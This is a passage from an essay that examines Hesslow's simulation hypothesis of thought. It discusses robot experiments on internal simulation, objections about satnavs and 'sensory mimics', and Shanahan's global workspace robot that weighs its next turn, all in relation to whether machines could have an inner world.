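The self-generated readings slightly helped the two types of network that had no memory, but did not help the recurrent network. Van Dartel and colleagues concluded that the simulation hypothesis "may be too specific", and that coping without sensory input may depend on internal feedback in general.

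This is a good reason not to treat success at a blind task as evidence of simulated perception. The brain is full of feedback connections, so it presumably has many ways of bridging a short gap in its input. But catching a falling object is not much like planning. The object always moves in the same direction at the same speed, so the robot only needs to keep some trace of where the object was heading. Tolman's rat at the junction has to find out what would follow from each of two turns before making either, and a memory of the recent past isn't enough for that.

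### Imagining a new route to the kitchen

*Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* (2016) comes closer to planning. It describes a simulated robot in a simulated apartment. The robot learned links between sensor readings and movements from human demonstrations, a method that resembles learning from experience more than evolution over thousands of generations does. It could reproduce the routes people had shown it. It could also run in a covert mode, in which the program blocked its movements and a forward model supplied its sensor readings.

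A robot shown one route from A to B and another from C to D can combine them to get from A to D if the two routes cross. The apartment robot produced new routes like this both when it moved and when it only simulated moving. The result supports Hesslow's argument that learned links can serve some of the functions of a map, at least where known routes meet. A separate signal specified the goal, so the robot did not have to choose where to go.

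Surprisingly, the robot reached its goal more often in simulation than when it actually moved. The paper links this to smaller prediction errors. This makes sense because in a simulation the next reading is whatever the model predicts, so nothing unexpected can push the robot off course. Planning by simulation can therefore mislead. Someone who imagines getting a sofa up a staircase may succeed every time because their imagined staircase leaves out the awkward bend.

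The simulated routes also differed in timing from the real ones, so the robot does not reproduce the close match from the first walking experiment with people.

According to *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen*, researchers have disagreed about how far such simulations can run. Hoffmann and Möller found that small errors built up as the chain of predictions got longer. Baldassarre's model avoided this problem even though its predictions were noisy. So even if Hesslow's chain has no limit in principle, its usefulness may depend on how the system handles errors.

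### Seeing without an object in the mind

Together, the robots make it plausible that learned links can support simple kinds of simulation. Whether this gives a robot an inner world is a separate question, which Hesslow approaches through an old puzzle. When someone imagines an apple, they seem to see one, but there is no apple inside their head. If they must be seeing something, it would have to be a strange object with no weight or physical location.

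Hesslow replies that nothing needs to be there. We can see people on a television, but there are no people inside it, and no "mental" people either. The television produces patterns of light on the retina much like those real people would produce. In the same way, Hesslow argues, the brain can produce activity in visual cortex that resembles what signals from the eyes normally cause. We then see an apple although there is no apple, mental or otherwise.

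This is a good argument against mental objects. If the brain does what it does when we see an apple, we don't also need to look at an inner picture of one. But a television can play in an empty room without anyone seeing anything. The comparison explains how a viewer can experience seeing people who are not there, but the explanation depends on there already being a viewer who has experiences.

The philosopher David Chalmers asked why physical processing should "give rise to a rich inner life at all". Hesslow thinks finding the mechanism behind our inner world would answer an important part of this question, though he recognises that Chalmers seems to be asking for more. He also says that many problems of consciousness are currently beyond the reach of neuroscience.

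His argument is therefore much stronger for people than for robots. People usually experience something when they look at an apple. If similar activity occurs when their eyes are closed, we can reasonably expect a similar experience, although evidence from aphantasia suggests that some visual activity can occur without one. We don't know whether the Khepera experiences anything when its sensor detects a rod. If it doesn't, producing the same readings internally would only reproduce a process without experience, and the readings that the 2005 robot produced internally differed from those of its sensors.

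### Why not every loop?

In *The inner world of a simple robot*, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) argue that there is a case for saying that a robot of this kind has an inner world in the same sense as humans. They accept that the robot is extremely simple, but think one could improve it, without adding any new principles, until it seemed reasonable to say that it has an inner world. Another of their 2007 papers, *Must Machines Be Zombies?*, extends the claim to subjective experience. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing.

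An obvious objection is that too many things would have an inner world. When a car enters a tunnel, its satnav may lose the satellite signal and estimate the car's position from its last known speed and direction. For a minute or two it runs on input it has generated itself, but hardly anyone would say it is imagining the road.

Hesslow raises this kind of objection in his lecture slides. He asks why the robot is not "merely a causal chain", and why we should not count any internal event as an inner world. In reply, he asks us to suppose that the robot could respond differently to different inputs, and in many ways to the same simulated input. For example, it might describe or draw an obstacle as well as steer around it.

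This is a sensible addition, and it fits his view of what imagining and seeing have in common. It might also solve the problem of input that does not resemble perception. A robot can time a turn using a few numbers that count steps, but it could not use them to draw an obstacle. If it had to draw, describe and avoid the obstacle using the same self-generated input, that input would need to contain much more information about the obstacle.

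Even so, it does not fully answer the objection. A satnav in a tunnel can use a single estimated position to move a marker on a map, announce the next exit and change the expected arrival time. Hesslow could say that these responses are too few, but then he has to say how many are enough. He could instead say that the satnav has a very primitive inner world, but then "inner world" no longer seems to mean what we have when we picture the way home.

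A further problem comes from imagining people who respond in all the right ways without the matching experience. In *partial zombies prostheses and a pretty hard problem*, such people wear a device that lets them act and communicate much as sighted people do. They have experiences, but perhaps only of language and not of seeing. The paper warns researchers not to assume that an inner life is an inevitable by-product of human-like behaviour. *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness*, a more recent paper, calls such people "sensory mimics" and argues that we need general criteria for predicting which things, including machines, have experiences.

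A sensory mimic could presumably describe an obstacle, point at it and draw it, so it would pass Hesslow's test without seeing anything. Hesslow could answer that the activity in the mimic's visual cortex does not resemble a seeing person's. But a robot has no visual cortex, so we would have to judge whether its internal activity resembles perception by what that activity does, and the mimic does very well by that standard.

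### An echo, or a model of oneself

Hesslow's slides also contain a more radical idea, which might explain why he thinks nothing further is needed. Suppose someone sees a ball. The sight prepares many responses at once, such as kicking it, catching it, drawing it or saying "ball". One response is selected and the others stop, but the unfinished responses can set off simulated perceptions, such as seeing oneself kick the ball. The person can report these afterwards by saying they saw the ball and thought about kicking it.

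In his slides, Hesslow asks at what point the person became conscious of the ball, and answers, "It didn't!" If I understand this correctly, he means that there are only responses, the simulated perceptions that follow them, which he calls an "echo in the brain", and the person's ability to report them, with no extra event in which the sight of the ball becomes conscious. A robot could have all three. This account might well explain why people say they were conscious of something, but anyone who thinks Chalmers has asked a good question will reply that it leaves out the experience itself.

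*A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) proposes a more specific requirement, that a robot should choose its actions by letting a model of itself interact with a model of the world. The paper comes from the CRONOS project, which built a robot with a human-like body for this purpose, and it suggests that the model of the robot might be a useful analogue of a conscious entity. The Khepera has no such model, since its modules link sensor readings to wheel speeds without keeping track of the robot as one thing among others. Requiring a self-model would exclude most satnavs, but it is not obvious why a system that models itself should have experiences if a system that models only a road does not.

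Behavioural tests have similar limits. Conscious Entities' *Robot Memory* discusses a proposal to look for an inner world in robots with two tests that psychologists use on infants. One tests whether the infant understands that a hidden object still exists. In the other, "A-not-B", an infant repeatedly finds a toy in one place and then watches someone hide it in another. Younger infants often keep searching the original place. A robot that passed both would show that it can keep track of things it can't currently detect. But van Dartel and colleagues' results suggest that various kinds of memory might be enough for that, and none obviously requires experience.

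### Simulation that reaches the whole brain

Murray Shanahan, who works on cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, thinks the simulation hypothesis may explain the content of conscious thought, but not what makes some brain activity conscious and some not. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (2006), he uses global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, to separate conscious from unconscious simulation.

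According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at the same time, mostly without our awareness. They compete for access to a "global workspace", and the winners can broadcast their information to all the others. Only the information they broadcast is conscious. Shanahan compares the workspace to a communications network because he does not think it is a single place in the brain.

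Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, applies this to Hesslow's chain. The brain's motor and sensory areas could activate each other through direct connections, without using the workspace, and the simulation would then be unconscious. Tolman's rat might avoid the left arm because a simulated sight of the dark box caused fear, but it would experience that sight only if its brain broadcast it widely.

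If Shanahan is right, simulation does not inevitably produce an inner world, and Hesslow needs another assumption. That assumption would be useful because it would rule out an inner world in the 2005 Khepera, whose two modules pass numbers directly to each other, and probably in the satnav. It would also fit Liu and colleagues' suggestion about the role of frontal and parietal areas in conscious images.

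The workspace might also help to explain how we imagine things that we have never done. Shanahan describes a schoolboy with some building bricks and a toy catapult that fires foam balls. The boy imagines joining two bricks together. His brain broadcasts this imagined object, so it also reaches the processes he uses to load the catapult. These respond because the joined bricks are about the right size and shape, and he realises that he can fire them. This would help to fill a gap in Hesslow's account of how we combine familiar experiences, because every process can respond to what is broadcast.

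Shanahan is less strict than Hesslow about where simulation takes place. He allows that the brain might simulate with the same circuits it uses to perceive and act, with separate copies of them, or with a mixture. Separate circuits would help explain why we rarely confuse imagination with reality, and why some people lose their sight but keep their mental images. But separate circuits would make it harder to explain why people with schizophrenia sometimes hear voices that seem real.

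As evidence for the workspace, Shanahan cites a study in which Gaillard and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of surgical patients. When a word stayed on a screen long enough for patients to report it, fast rhythmic activity increased about 200 milliseconds later and lasted for about another 200. This did not happen when the word appeared too briefly to report. Shanahan calls such evidence sparse and preliminary, and it concerns words that people saw, not things they imagined. He suggests first finding out which patterns of brain activity accompany sights that people can report, then looking for similar patterns when people are told to imagine something, and finally when their thoughts wander.

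Shanahan rejects the objection that we would still learn nothing about private experience from this, because he thinks it assumes a hidden inner realm that does not exist. He thinks the best possible theory explains everything people can observe, including what others say about their experiences, and that we should not ask whether it leaves something out. His view is close to Hesslow's and far from Chalmers's.

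### A robot that considers its next turn

Shanahan also built a simulated robot to show that the two theories can work together. It was a Khepera with a camera and a control system of almost 40,000 artificial neurons. The robot faced a green cylinder, with a red one to its right and a blue one to its left, both out of view. Shanahan set up its associations in advance, so that green led most strongly to turning right, red counted as bad and blue as good.

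In a typical run, the system prepared a right turn when the green cylinder came into view, but held the movement back. It then broadcast the cylinder's image to three areas, one of which linked it to the red cylinder. The image of the red cylinder appeared in the workspace and activated the "punish" neurons, which made the right turn less likely. The system next tried a left turn, which led to the image of the blue cylinder and activated the "reward" neurons. The robot moved only then, about 17 seconds after the green cylinder came into view.

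This is almost exactly Hesslow's explanation of Tolman's rats, and Shanahan points out the similarity. Unlike the 2005 robot, this one held back its actions and used their simulated results to choose between them. It shows that Hesslow's explanation can work as a mechanism, but not that rats use that mechanism. It also doesn't show how rats would learn the associations, because the robot got its associations from a script.

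The robot's workspace broadcast information, so by a simple reading of the theory some of its processing was conscious. Shanahan used the word "conscious" only in quotation marks. He thought the robot's surroundings, internal activity and behaviour were all too limited for anyone to take the word literally. He also thought we might find it harder to be so cautious about a human-like robot in a natural environment, with 100,000 areas receiving the broadcast. In 2006 he called such a robot "pure science fiction". But if three areas are too few and 100,000 might be enough, broadcasting can't be all that matters, and he does not say how rich a robot's life would have to be for the word to apply literally.
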